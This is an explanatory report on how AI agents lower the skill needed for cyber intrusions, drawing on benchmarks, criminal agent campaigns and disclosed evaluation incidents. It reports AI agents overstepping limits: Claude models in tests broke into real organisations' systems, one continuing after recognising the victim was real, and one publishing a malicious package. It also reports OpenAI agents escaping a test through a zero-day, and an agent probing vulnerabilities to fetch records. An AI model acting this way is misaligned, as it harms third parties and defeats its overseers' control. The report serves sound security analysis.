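# How much technical skill AI-assisted cyber intrusions require

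## What technical skill means in a cyber intrusion

A cyber intrusion is an unauthorised entry into someone else's computer or network, usually to steal data, spy, extort money or cause damage. For most of the history of computing, a person had to direct each step, using whatever programs they could write, buy or find. AI systems can now take over many of those steps. In June 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States) warned that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors" (NSA, *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement*, 2026). How far it has lowered them depends on the barrier, since some ways of breaking into a computer have always required more skill than others. Guessing a weak password, for example, takes less skill than discovering a software flaw that nobody has noticed.

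The operator is the person who directs an AI system during an attack or a test. An agent is an AI model that runs tools and takes many steps toward a goal on its own. A model by itself only produces text, so an agent also needs a harness, the software that gives the model tools, memory and a way to act. Some researchers call this software scaffolding.

### The stages of an intrusion

Defenders usually describe an intrusion as a sequence of stages. *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, by Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin of the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, borrowed the military term "kill chain" for a sequence of seven phases. The intruder studies the target, builds a malicious payload, delivers it, triggers it, installs a foothold, opens a channel for remote control, and then does what they came to do. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American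 non-profit MITRE, is newer and far more detailed. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 edition sorts attacks on company networks into 15 tactics, which are the intruder's goals at a given moment, and lists 227 techniques for reaching them. That edition also added AI-enabled techniques and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure to the catalogue.

Finding a target means learning what technology an organisation uses and who works there. Hutchins and colleagues describe intruders searching conference proceedings and mailing lists for email addresses, relationships and hints about technology. This work required more patience than technical knowledge, although judging from outside which machines mattered took experience.

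Getting in could require anything from almost no knowledge to years of specialist training, depending on the weakness the intruder used. An intruder could also rely on social skill, persuading an employee to open a file instead of searching for a flaw in the software.

The first account an intruder controls is often an ordinary one with access to little of interest. Going from there to an administrator's powers, which ATT&CK calls privilege escalation, traditionally required a good understanding of how an operating system decides who may do what. The difficulty of keeping access varies widely. Ben Buchanan's *The Legend of Sophistication in Cyber Operations*, published by the Belfer Center, explains that most malicious code installs itself like any other program and disappears when the victim reinstalls the system. A few groups have hidden their code in the software built into the hardware,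 where it survives a complete wipe of the disk.

Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine to others in the same network. The intruder has to learn how an unfamiliar network is set up, including which machines trust one another, where the credentials are, and which server holds the valuable data. Intruders who lack this knowledge get stuck. Buchanan writes that the intruders who attacked the Sands casino company in 2014 wiped many computers, but their poor understanding of the network limited how far their destructive code spread.

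The skills needed in the last stage depend on the intruder's aim. Stealing data means collecting it and sending it out without raising an alarm. Extortion requires negotiating and laundering money, which are hardly computing skills. Physical sabotage demands the most skill, because the intruder has to understand the machinery as well as the computers that control it. The Stuxnet worm destroyed centrifuges over time while hiding the damage from the people running them.

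A full operation of this kind can take an expert weeks or months, according to *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a scoring method from Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks. Every stage has to succeed, so excelling at one is not enough. Hutchins and colleagues give the example of an intruder who uses a new zero-day, a vulnerability that has no fix because the software's maker does not know about it, but reuses familiar tools in other stages. The intrusion can still fail because defenders recognise the tools. They conclude that attackers have no inherent advantage. This holds best for a defender facing one determined opponent. An intruder who does not care which victim they get can try the same chain of steps on thousands of networks and succeed on the few where nothing interrupts it.

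### Four kinds of way in

The easiest way into a system is to log in with a working password. An intruder with valid credentials (passwords, keys or tokens that give access) doesn't need to exploit a software flaw. Intruders long relied on guessing passwords from lists of common choices. Mass leaks then gave them real username and password pairs to try on other sites, as *A “sophisticated attack”?* (Collier and Clayton, 2022) points out. Neither method requires much understanding of the target system.

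A misconfiguration is a security error that an administrator makes when setting up a system, such as leaving a service open without a password, rather than a flaw in the software itself. To exploit it, an intruder has to recognise the error and know the service well enough to use what it exposes. This takes more skill than logging in, but much less than finding a bug.

An intruder can also get in through a known vulnerability. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets someone do what they should not be able to do, and it is known once somebody has disclosed it publicly, usually with a fix that some users have not installed. An exploit is a working method or program that takes advantage of the flaw. The skill required varies more here than for any other way in. If a reliable exploit is already circulating, the intruder only has to run it against a machine without the fix. Otherwise, someone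 has to study the fix, work out what it repairs and write an exploit from that, which Collier and Clayton count among the more sophisticated things professional intruders do.

Zero-days are the hardest, because the intruder has to find the flaw as well as exploit it. Collier and Clayton, writing in 2022, judge that only a "tiny" number of people can invent new attack methods, and that most of them work in intelligence agencies, universities and security companies. They add that much vulnerability research consists of finding new instances of familiar kinds of bug, a good deal of it with automated tools, and that entirely new classes of attack are rare. One would expect AI systems to take over this kind of research early, because it is laborious, follows patterns and was already partly automated.

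This order describes the difficulty for whoever goes first. *Tracking and Tracing Cyber-Attacks* (Lipson, 2002), by Howard Lipson of the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that coordinates responses to internet attacks, describes what happens afterwards. An expert discovers a vulnerability and breaks into a few systems. Crude exploit tools then reach novices, automated tools follow, and the number of incidents peaks before warnings and fixes bring it down. A flaw that takes a specialist to exploit one month can therefore be exploitable by almost anyone a few months later. Sometimes the gap is much shorter. Collier and Clayton cite Heartbleed in 2014 and a flaw in a widely used Java logging component in 2021 as rare cases where a trivially exploitable weakness in common software led to mass attacks within hours.

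### What "sophisticated" can mean

In 2015 intruders stole customer records from the British telecoms company TalkTalk, which told customers that criminals' attacks were "becoming ever more sophisticated". Police arrested three teenagers and a 20-year-old. Collier and Clayton observe that the technique had existed since before the teenagers were born. The regulator fined TalkTalk £400,000 for neglecting basic security. Collier and Clayton find that almost every reported cybercrime is called sophisticated, and they think incentives explain most of this. Victims are less embarrassed if the attacker seems highly skilled, police can excuse a failed investigation or make an arrest look more impressive, and security companies can sell more products. Buchanan's Belfer Center paper adds that a victim's insurance claim looks better if no reasonable precaution would have helped.

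Buchanan tries to make the term useful by tying it to things an investigator can observe, such as where the tools came from, how well the intruders isolated one operation from another, how fast they worked, what basic mistakes they made and how ambitious the mission was. He deliberately leaves out whether the attack succeeded. He also separates sophisticated actors from sophisticated operations, because capable groups have good reasons to use the simplest tool that will do the job. Simple tools are cheap, they reveal less about their user, and losing one does little harm. For example, the group that the security company Kaspersky named Equation, very probably part of the US National Security Agency, could hide in the firmware of hard drives from 12 manufacturers, but researchers believe it used this method only five times.

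So an easy technique never proved that the attacker was unskilled. A hard technique seemed to be stronger evidence of a capable attacker, because some expert had to have built it, but it was never proof, since tools can be copied or sold. Guitton and Korzak (2013), in *The Sophistication Criterion For Attribution*, warned that the sophistication of an attack may not be enough to establish who was behind it. AI makes a hard technique much weaker evidence of the attacker's skill.

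When an intrusion involves an AI system, "sophistication" can refer to three separate things. The first is the difficulty of the technique, which is how much expertise a step requires from a person or machine performing it without a ready-made tool. The second is the ability of the AI system, which is what a particular model in a particular harness can accomplish once someone gives it a task. The third is the skill of the operator, which covers what the person knows and what they contribute beyond stating the goal.

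The difficulty of the technique, the ability of the agent and the skill of the operator can differ widely within one intrusion. Suppose a man who has never written a program tells a capable agent, in one sentence, to get him a small company's customer records. The agent finds no misconfigurations or missing updates, so it examines the company's file-sharing software, discovers an unreported flaw, writes an exploit and copies the records. The man then demands payment into an account in his own name, and the police catch him within a week. The technique was hard and the agent was able, but the operator was a beginner, and he was caught because of the one step he handled himself. Now suppose a veteran intruder gives the same agent a password she bought and has it log in. This technique is among the easiest, and an investigator could not tell from it how skilled she or the agent is.

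### Script kiddies and Schneier's argument

Long before AI, people broke into computers with tools they lacked the skill to write. Security professionals contemptuously call someone who relies on other people's programs a "script kiddie". *Know Your Enemy* (2000), by the Honeynet Project, a group that studied attackers by watching them at work, describes the script kiddie as "someone looking for the easy kill". Script kiddies took a small number of exploits and searched the entire internet for machines vulnerable to one of them. They could start a tool and come back several days later for the results. Some wrote their own tools, while others barely knew which command to type. They were dangerous because there were many of them and they chose victims at random, so even obscure systems were at risk.

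Lipson drew the general trend as two crossing lines, with attacks becoming more sophisticated from 1980 to 2000 while the average intruder's knowledge fell. He attributed this to experts who kept packaging what they knew into toolkits that a novice could operate with a mouse. The chart is a sketch, with "high" and "low" on its axis and no measurements behind the lines, but later research fits his explanation. Collier and Clayton find that buyers of tools and services cause most of the direct harm in cybercrime, and that their talents resemble those of a small-business owner. These buyers tend to move into a type of crime after better tools have reduced the skill it requires.

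In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, first published in *The Guardian* and posted on Schneier on Security on 8 July 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier argues that skill and ability were the same thing for most of history, because people had to learn how to do something before they could do it. He gives the example of L0pht, a group of seven hackers who told the US Senate in 1998 that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. He calls the claim partly bravado, but it rested on real expertise. Computers separated skill from ability, he argues, and script kiddies, who relied on prewritten tools, had some of the ability with hardly any of the skill. In his view, AI is widening the gap faster than those tools did, because current systems can break into networks and steal data with little detailed direction.

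Schneier worries most about who the new attackers will be. Doctors know how to poison people and bridge engineers know how to bring down a bridge, but few of them do it. He credits their long training, which teaches a profession's ethics along with its knowledge. Someone who relies on AI for the ability skips that training. He doubts that safeguards in commercial models will help for long, since people will share open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify) that have no such safeguards. He also doesn't think developers can remove the dangerous knowledge, because finding a flaw to fix it takes the same knowledge as finding it to attack. He overstates one point when he calls smaller open models "just as good" as the leading commercial ones. The best open-weight models still trail by some months, though a delay that short does little to weaken an argument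 about the long term.

One reader of Schneier's blog objected that the number of script kiddies is irrelevant, since a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is right about people running the same program, but much less convincing about people using agents. The Honeynet Project found that most script-kiddie tools did a single thing and offered few options, so a tool that met an unexpected obstacle failed. An agent can read the error message and try something else. Another reader suggested that long training also filters people, because teachers fail students who seem dangerous. This changes Schneier's explanation of why murderous doctors are rare, but not his conclusion, because a person who uses an agent instead of training also avoids the filter.

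Schneier's essay is weakest where he grants that AI systems "all do better in the hands of skilled attackers" without saying how much better. A small difference would mean that operator skill hardly matters any more, while a large one would mean that AI has mostly made experts more productive and that the novice in the invented case is still an exception. An essay cannot settle which is true. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation RAND, addressed the question in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*.

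### How testers examine the AI system by itself

Most available measurements assess the AI system's ability but not the operator's. One of the two main kinds of exercise testers use is the capture-the-flag task, in which the agent has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a deliberately vulnerable system. Finding the text proves that the attack worked, which makes scoring simple. Each task usually covers one problem, such as exploiting a single flaw, so a good score shows that the agent can use a particular technique but not that it could carry out a whole intrusion.

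A cyber range is a simulated network in which testers can run a multi-step attack. *Cyber Ranges*, from the US standards agency NIST, describes ranges as safe and legal places for people to practise, and AI testers have adopted them too. Mahmoud Ghanem of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models, explains why in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025). He says the capture-the-flag tasks his team had been adapting were too simple and unrealistic, and poorly represented the monitoring that a real intruder has to get past. The Last Ones, a range used by AI researchers, imitates a corporate network. The attack takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance through credential theft and lateral movement to removing data from a protected database. Testers group the steps into nine milestones to see how far an agent got even when it did not finish.

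A model's score on a cyber range depends on its harness and token budget as much as on the network. In the runs that *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reanalyses, the harness put the model in a loop of reasoning and acting, gave it a standard collection of security-testing programs, and condensed earlier parts of the record so that it could keep working through a very long attempt. The token budget, which limits how much text the model can read and write in one attempt, went up to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Specialists chose the model, the harness and the budget, and a novice who starts with only the model would have to find the other two elsewhere.

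## Weak passwords, exposed credentials and misconfigured systems

The easiest intrusions exploit careless mistakes, such as a guessable password or a service left open. Attackers have relied on such mistakes for decades. AI agents use the same methods, but they can search thousands of systems for these mistakes, try each one and work out what it gives access to, which is tedious work for a person.

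### The break-ins during Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations while taking capture-the-flag tests. It found the break-ins in six of the 141,006 test runs it reviewed after OpenAI reported that its own models had escaped a test through a zero-day and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that the models could reach the internet because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner Irregular had noticed. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, so for most of each run it treated the real systems it found as part of the exercise.

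Anthropic says the models used "basic techniques", such as exploiting weak passwords and endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests) that required no login. The models found no complex vulnerabilities. Four of the six runs affected the same organisation, whose web address happened to match the name of the fictional company in the test. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's live data.

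In another run, an internal research model that could not reach its target scanned about 9,000 other targets and broke into one company's web application. It read credentials from an exposed debugging page and used SQL injection, an old technique for inserting database commands into text submitted to a website. The research model stopped once it concluded that its victim was real, but Opus 4.7 continued after reaching the same conclusion in all four of its runs.

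The remaining run was less basic. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public registry for the Python programming language, expecting the fictional company's computers to install it. Instead, 15 real systems downloaded and ran the package in about an hour. One of them belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. Claude obtained that company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated packages from the registry as safe to install, which would make this another misconfiguration. But the attack required a plan with many steps, which a beginner would have struggled to think of.

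Six in 141,006 is not a success rate, because Anthropic counted all the runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and does not say in how many Claude attacked a real system and failed. The scan of 9,000 targets is more informative. One success in 9,000 would be far too low a rate for an intruder targeting a particular company, but it may be enough for one who will take any victim.

Nobody chose these victims or suggested how to get in, so the runs show what the agents could do without a skilled operator directing the attack. But specialists had built the setup, as in other tests, and the models ran without the misuse filters and monitoring that Anthropic puts around its public products, so the results don't show what a member of the public could get from the same models. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the behaviour.

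Perhaps the most worrying part is that the victims did not know. The earliest incident dates from April, and Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July. The two it managed to reach had not detected anything, and Anthropic itself had not noticed the incidents until it went looking.

### Why attackers used to leave easy targets alone

On 1 October, OpenAI said it had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have accessed their systems during testing, according to the Axios report *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation* (Sabin, 2026). There were probably fewer break-ins than that, because in many of the newly reported cases the agents were using publicly available databases and websites. When agents did break rules, they used stolen logins and exposed keys, as human intruders do. Jack Cable, a security researcher who studied some of the cases, called the hacks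 "quite rudimentary". Sabin concludes that agents can overwhelm the internet's defences without new methods, because they can run existing ones faster. Michael Morgenstern, a consultant she interviewed, said of these methods that "a single person with AI can run them at scale."

Adrian Sanabria writes in *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (2026) that human attackers had not already broken into every badly secured company because there were "too many easy hacking targets and not enough attackers". Sanabria, who advises companies on the attacks they are likely to face, thinks an ordinary company was fairly safe because criminals were unlikely to get round to it.

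Sanabria's main example is the 2016 theft of data from the taxi company Uber. He says two criminals hired a programmer to write a script that tested which leaked usernames and passwords opened private accounts on GitHub, a site where developers store code. The script found more than 100,000 that worked. The pair listed the organisations behind these accounts by the popularity of their websites, and Uber ranked first. Sanabria says they had time to use only one other set of credentials before their arrest, leaving 99.997% unused.

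Official accounts confirm the outline of this story but not the numbers. *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, 2019) reports that Brandon Glover and Vasile Mereacre admitted using stolen credentials to take the records of 57 million Uber users from the company's Amazon cloud storage. *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025), the appeal opinion in the related prosecution of Uber's security chief, adds that the keys to that storage were in code on Uber's private GitHub account. A hacker had also got into Uber's storage in 2014 with a key left in code on GitHub.

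Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor McKeown's account of the breach mentions 100,000 working credentials, so that figure rests on Sanabria's account. His count of "one other" victim looks too low. The prosecutors refer to "several victim corporations", and Courthouse News' *Former Uber security chief details hunt for hackers behind 2016 data breach* quotes an investigator's report that the two men were surprised how easily they had hacked Uber "and others, including StubHub, Angie's List". His percentage also doesn't quite match his numbers, since using two sets out of 100,000 would leave 99.998% unused. One victim can also account for several credentials. Infosecurity Magazine's *Uber Slapped with £385K ICO Fine for Major Breach* reports that the hackers had passwords for the GitHub accounts of 12 Uber employees.

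The argument still holds after these corrections if the 100,000 figure is even roughly right. If the pair had robbed 20 companies, they would still have used only a tiny part of what they found.

Glover and Mereacre may have lacked skill as well as time. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, they gave the Uber credentials to a "technically proficient hacker", who identified the files containing the user records. If Sanabria is right about the programmer, they brought in outside skill twice for one theft. Mereacre testified that he and Glover had modelled their hack on others they had read about in online forums, and that they were struck when one of the keys worked, Courthouse News reported. The method was public and the skill it took was modest, but the two men still needed somebody with that skill and the time to use it.

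AI changes what attackers can automate after they find a leaked password that works. In 2016, an ordinary script could already test leaked passwords in bulk, but it could not open each account, read unfamiliar code, recognise a key and judge whether the data behind it was worth stealing. People had to do that one account at a time. If each credential took an hour (an invented but plausible figure), 100,000 credentials would take one person about 50 working years.

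The same imbalance appeared a decade later. *A Hacker Hired AI as a Full-Time Employee* (Bennett, 2026) describes an operation that scanned millions of targets for exposed configuration files, which often contain passwords. It compromised more than 900 companies and collected over 30,000 credential files. The operator used an AI coding agent to analyse code and fix problems. Bennett's employer sells security products, so the dramatic title deserves some suspicion, but the division of work is believable. A scanner still needs the fewest resources to check millions of systems, and an agent is more useful for work a scanner can't do.

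### What persistence and scale add

Mythos 5 was persistent in trying to publish its package. It needed an account on the registry, which required an email address, which required a phone number. It could not find a free number, and it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one without success, but it eventually found an email provider that would accept it. Anthropic remarks that a human participant would probably have realized from the effort required that this was no longer an exercise. That effort would also have put off many criminals, who pick easy targets to avoid hard work.

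Agents can be persistent even when nobody wants an attack. Sabin reports that an agent asked to find Canadian divorce records from the early 1900s ran into obstacles and began testing for security vulnerabilities as another way to get them. The agent showed poor judgement more than hacking skill, but an attacker would get the same persistence without having to ask for it.

The best evidence on scale comes from criminals' use of Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents. *Inside Cairn* (Snorre, 2026), published by the security firm NorForge, found more than 20 Cairn control panels on the open internet that were probably run by criminals. The busiest group of panels listed over 1,100 attack projects. *How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026), published by Reuters, reported that one Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into the websites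 of more than 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere. *One Operator's AI Agents Breach Websites at More Than 100 Companies* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the hacker had tried to break into more than 1,200 sites.

Developers know how to prevent most of the weaknesses. Sanabria lists endpoints without a login, accounts with more permissions than they needed and sites that accepted malicious uploads. Some of these are flaws in a company's own web code, which makes them vulnerabilities as well as signs of carelessness, and the two are hard to tell apart on small websites. He reports that the attackers spent $4.17 per target and about $50 per successful break-in, and that around 90% of attempts failed. These figures agree fairly well with the Reuters count, since 1,200 attempts at $4.17 come to about $5,000, or $50 for each of 100 companies.

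Sanabria calls this inefficient and relatively expensive, and he rightly points to the failure rate as evidence that AI can't hack everything. An expert would have wasted less effort on each site, but an expert's time costs far more than $4.17, and few experts would spend it on 1,200 shops in the hope of getting into 100. A person who failed nine times out of ten would probably get discouraged, whereas agents go straight on to the next attempt, and each failure costs the operator about four dollars.

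At that price, many agents working at once could go through the 100,000 credentials in the Uber story for about $417,000. The true cost would probably be lower, because someone with a working password has already done part of the job, but it is still more than most petty criminals have. The main limit is now money rather than time. That limit is easier to get around, because an operator can start with a few hundred targets and, if those make money, use the proceeds to pay for the next few hundred.

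### Noise, detection and getting paid

Trying thousands of targets makes an attack easier to notice. In June 2016, a few months before the Uber theft, GitHub noticed unauthorised attempts to get into a large number of its accounts with passwords leaked from other companies, and reset the passwords of the affected accounts (Paganini, 2016, *GitHub said that leaked passwords were used to access its accounts*). PyPI's automatic security systems removed Claude's malicious package after about an hour. Both defenders run large platforms, so they can see a whole campaign at once. A small company sees only the few requests that reach its own server, and these are easy to miss among the automated scans that every public system receives.

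Detection also came too late to help much in either case. Glover and Mereacre got into GitHub accounts in the autumn despite the resets, and 15 systems ran the package within an hour. But the victims in Anthropic's disclosure are a poor sample for judging how often defenders notice intrusions. A company that spotted an agent and locked it out in time would not appear among the three, so two undetected break-ins do not show that most companies would have missed the activity.

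Getting paid for an intrusion can be harder than breaking in. The hackers who broke into Uber were surprised by how easy it was, but getting their money took a month. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, they first contacted Uber on 14 November 2016, negotiated for three weeks and received the second half of their $100,000 on 14 December. Uber's staff spent that time tracking them down. Courthouse News reported that the hackers revealed an internet address when they signed a confidentiality agreement online, and by early January Uber's representatives had met both men in person. LinkedIn, the parent company of another victim, paid nothing and tried to lure the extortionists into revealing who they were. The two men broke off contact that same month. The record suggests that they left the remaining credentials alone at least partly because they had been tracked down.

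An agent could write the extortion emails, perhaps better than a person could. But each demand would still carry a risk of getting caught, because victims who negotiate have a reason to investigate and payments have to go somewhere that could be traced. That risk grows with the number of break-ins. The hacker in the Cairn campaign may not have reached the extortion stage. Snorre judges that the busiest group was trying to secure lasting access to online shops to make money from it later, and Reuters could not determine whether any data had been stolen. Nobody has published what the break-ins eventually earned, so it is unclear whether $50 for each was a bargain.

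The operator's attention is limited too. SC Media described an attack in which an intruder ran hundreds of agents against flaws in the printing software PaperCut. The security company GreyNoise found gaps of several days between the first entry and the takeover of an administrator's account, which it attributed to "a lack of action" by the attacker. The agents did the overwhelming majority of the tasks by themselves, but some of their successes evidently went unused until a person returned to check them. This delay gives defenders a few days to respond that they would not have in a fully automatic attack.

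Researchers at the University of Edinburgh and two other British universities studied a collection of 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and found that criminals had been struggling to adopt AI, mainly because they lacked the skills or resources to innovate. According to the University of Strathclyde, one of the researchers said the criminals' experiments were "not yet translating into widespread, step-change capability". This is evidence against the claim that AI has already made the average forum member a capable intruder. It is weaker evidence about the number of victims, because a single operator can try 1,200 websites in a few weeks.

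## Exploiting known and unknown software vulnerabilities

The criminals behind the Cairn campaign exploited careless mistakes on small websites. Getting into a well-maintained browser or operating system usually requires exploiting a vulnerability in the software itself. How hard this is depends on how much others have already published about the flaw.

### What the attacker starts with

A published exploit is a finished program that the attacker may only have to adjust for a different version of the software. Someone who writes an exploit for a known vulnerability starts with a public description and often the fix. Comparing the code before and after the fix shows which lines were wrong. The attacker then has to construct an input that makes the software reach those lines and misbehave.

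Most of the flaws that researchers use to test AI make a program read or write memory outside the area it should use. By itself, this normally just crashes the program. To take control, an attacker has to turn the error into a reliable way to read and change memory, then make the program run the attacker's instructions. Modern software is designed to make this difficult. It loads code at unpredictable addresses, so the attacker doesn't know where to find it, and runs risky components in a sandbox, which restricts their access to the rest of the computer. Attackers often need several vulnerabilities to get past all these defences.

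Someone looking for a zero-day doesn't know whether the software contains a usable flaw or where it might be, and may spend weeks on code that turns out to have none. If the maker keeps the source code secret, they first have to work out what the program does from the compiled version.

Three benchmarks measure different parts of this work, using real vulnerabilities that developers have already fixed. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gave agents a description of a flaw and asked them to trigger it. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) gave agents an input that triggered the flaw and asked for a working attack. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gave agents the fix instead and recorded how far each one got.

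| | CyberGym | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws | 1,507 in 188 open-source projects | 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8, 193 in the Linux kernel | 41 in V8 |
| The agent receives | Source code and a description | Source code, a description and a triggering input | Source code, a description and the fix |
| The agent must produce | An input that triggers the flaw | An attack that runs the agent's own code | Up to 16 graded steps, ending with running its own code |
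| Defences against exploits | Not part of the test | Off in the main test | On |
| Main limit | Varies with the harness | Two hours | 300 turns, three attempts |

V8 is the part of the Chrome browser that runs the programs embedded in web pages, and the kernel is the core of an operating system. CyberGym also has an optional setting that gives the agent only the source code, as a zero-day hunter would have. A follow-up benchmark, *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), has 920 tasks in which the agent must find a flaw, trigger it and write a fix.

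### Triggering a known flaw

In CyberGym, an attempt succeeds if the agent's input crashes the old version of a program but not the fixed one. The agent has to trace a path from where the program reads its input to the faulty line, sometimes through thousands of files. Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known vulnerability from a public report. In their own 2025 tests, OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest success rate, at 22.0%.

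A year later, the leading models were approaching the benchmark's maximum score. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives scores of 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Claude Mythos 5 and 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5-Cyber only to verified defenders.

These scores are probably a little too high. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked every task and found that in 22.4% of them the description, the fix and the program versions did not properly match. They also examined a run in which GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 85.3%. Some of its inputs crashed the program through a different flaw, which the newer version also fixed. Counting only hits on the intended flaw lowered the score to 78.8%. An AI model made many of these judgements, and Ding and Wu accept that they need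 independent validation. The correction is small, though, and it matters more to a defender checking for one particular vulnerability than to an attacker, who would accept either flaw.

### Turning a flaw into an attack

Until early 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 almost never managed to write an exploit by itself. In April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported that this new model, which Anthropic was withholding from general release, was far better at writing exploits. The researchers gave it a list of 100 known Linux kernel vulnerabilities. It picked 40 that looked exploitable and wrote working exploits for more than half of them, with no human help after the first prompt.

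Anthropic was describing its own product, but the two academic benchmarks published in May supported its main claim. On ExploitGym, Mythos Preview produced working attacks for 157 of the 898 flaws (17.5%), GPT-5.5 did so for 120 (13.4%), and Opus 4.6 did so for 15. The kernel was the hardest target, where GPT-5.5 had 22 successes and Mythos Preview had 12.

These totals exclude attacks that succeeded through a different flaw in the same program. With those included, Mythos Preview succeeded 226 times and GPT-5.5 210 times. In most of the divergent runs that Wang and colleagues inspected, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw close to the assigned one. Occasionally it gave up on the assigned flaw and searched the rest of the program for another. An operator who gives an agent a known vulnerability may therefore get an attack that exploits an unknown one, without asking for it or realising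 it.

The two-hour limit held the scores down, since Mythos Preview kept finding new solutions when Wang and colleagues gave it six hours. Some of the flaws may be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown. GPT-5.5 cost an average of about $35 per task, or roughly $260 per success with failed attempts included.

ExploitBench shows in more detail where agents get stuck. An agent has to reach the faulty code, trigger the flaw, gain control of memory inside V8's sandbox, extend that control beyond the sandbox and run its own code. All the models usually reached the code, which the fix pointed to. Several publicly available models gained some control inside the sandbox but almost never beyond it. Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 of the 41 flaws. GPT-5.5 was the only other model to do so, on one flaw, when Lee and Brumley replaced their standard harness with OpenAI's.

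Mythos Preview's attempts cost about $204 each. It made three attempts at each of 41 flaws, which works out to about $1,400 for every flaw it fully exploited. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw of this kind. A bounty is only a rough guide to what expert labour costs, but the comparison suggests the model was already much cheaper than the people who used to do this work.

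*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes an exploit by Mythos Preview that surprised an expert, Lee. Lee had once discussed the same plan of attack with the developer of an existing exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex. Lee said the model carried it out "cleanly and flawlessly". The known exploits for that flaw worked only some of the time, while the model's worked almost every time.

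Lee and Brumley also tested whether it helped to have software remind agents to submit partial work, or to continue if they gave up early. With the reminders, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13, but Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 instead of 16, and Mythos Preview fully exploited 16 flaws instead of 18. An experienced operator might well have helped more, since expert advice is better than automatic reminders. Still, the choice of model mattered far more than the reminders, and choosing the best available model takes no hacking skill.

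Scores rose quickly over the summer. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. On ExploitGym, Astra scored 42.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol 30.3% and Claude Fable 5.1 30.4%. These ExploitGym figures are hard to compare with the original ones. Neowin reports that OpenAI measured 25.95% for GPT-5.5, almost twice the academic team's figure, so the conditions or the scoring must have differed. But OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra together, and the improvement between them is large. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on both benchmarks.

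OpenAI turned off its production safeguards for these tests, so the benchmark scores leave out an obstacle that an operator with no special access would face. At launch, OpenAI had trained and configured Astra not to write exploits, even for known vulnerabilities, so the released model would have refused a member of the public who asked for one. When Wang and colleagues turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, an earlier model, the filters stopped 88.2% of attempts before the agent had used a single tool, and the rest made no progress toward an exploit.

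### Finding zero-days

Finding zero-days with Mythos Preview took little human direction. Carlini and colleagues gave the model a program's source code and a short request to find a security vulnerability. Many copies of the model worked in parallel on different files, and another copy checked their reports. For almost all of the discoveries, people did nothing more until it was time to verify and report them.

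The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would let an attacker crash machines remotely. The search took about a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen other findings. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure means little because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A similar search of FFmpeg, a widely used video library, cost about $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities, including one that people and automated testing tools had missed for 16 years.

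Mythos Preview could also exploit some of the flaws it found. In the FreeBSD operating system, it discovered a 17-year-old flaw and wrote an exploit that let anyone who could reach a server over the internet take complete control of it. It did this in several hours without human help. An outside company had shown that Opus 4.6, one model generation older, could exploit the same flaw, but only with a specialist's guidance.

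The model also had limits. It found many flaws in the Linux kernel that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had not exploited any of them, because the kernel has several layers of defence. It succeeded only with attacks that start from an account on the machine and raise that account's privileges. It also failed to write a working exploit for a flaw it had found in software that separates customers' systems on shared servers. One of its most impressive browser attacks came from researchers working with the model to make an exploit it had written more damaging.

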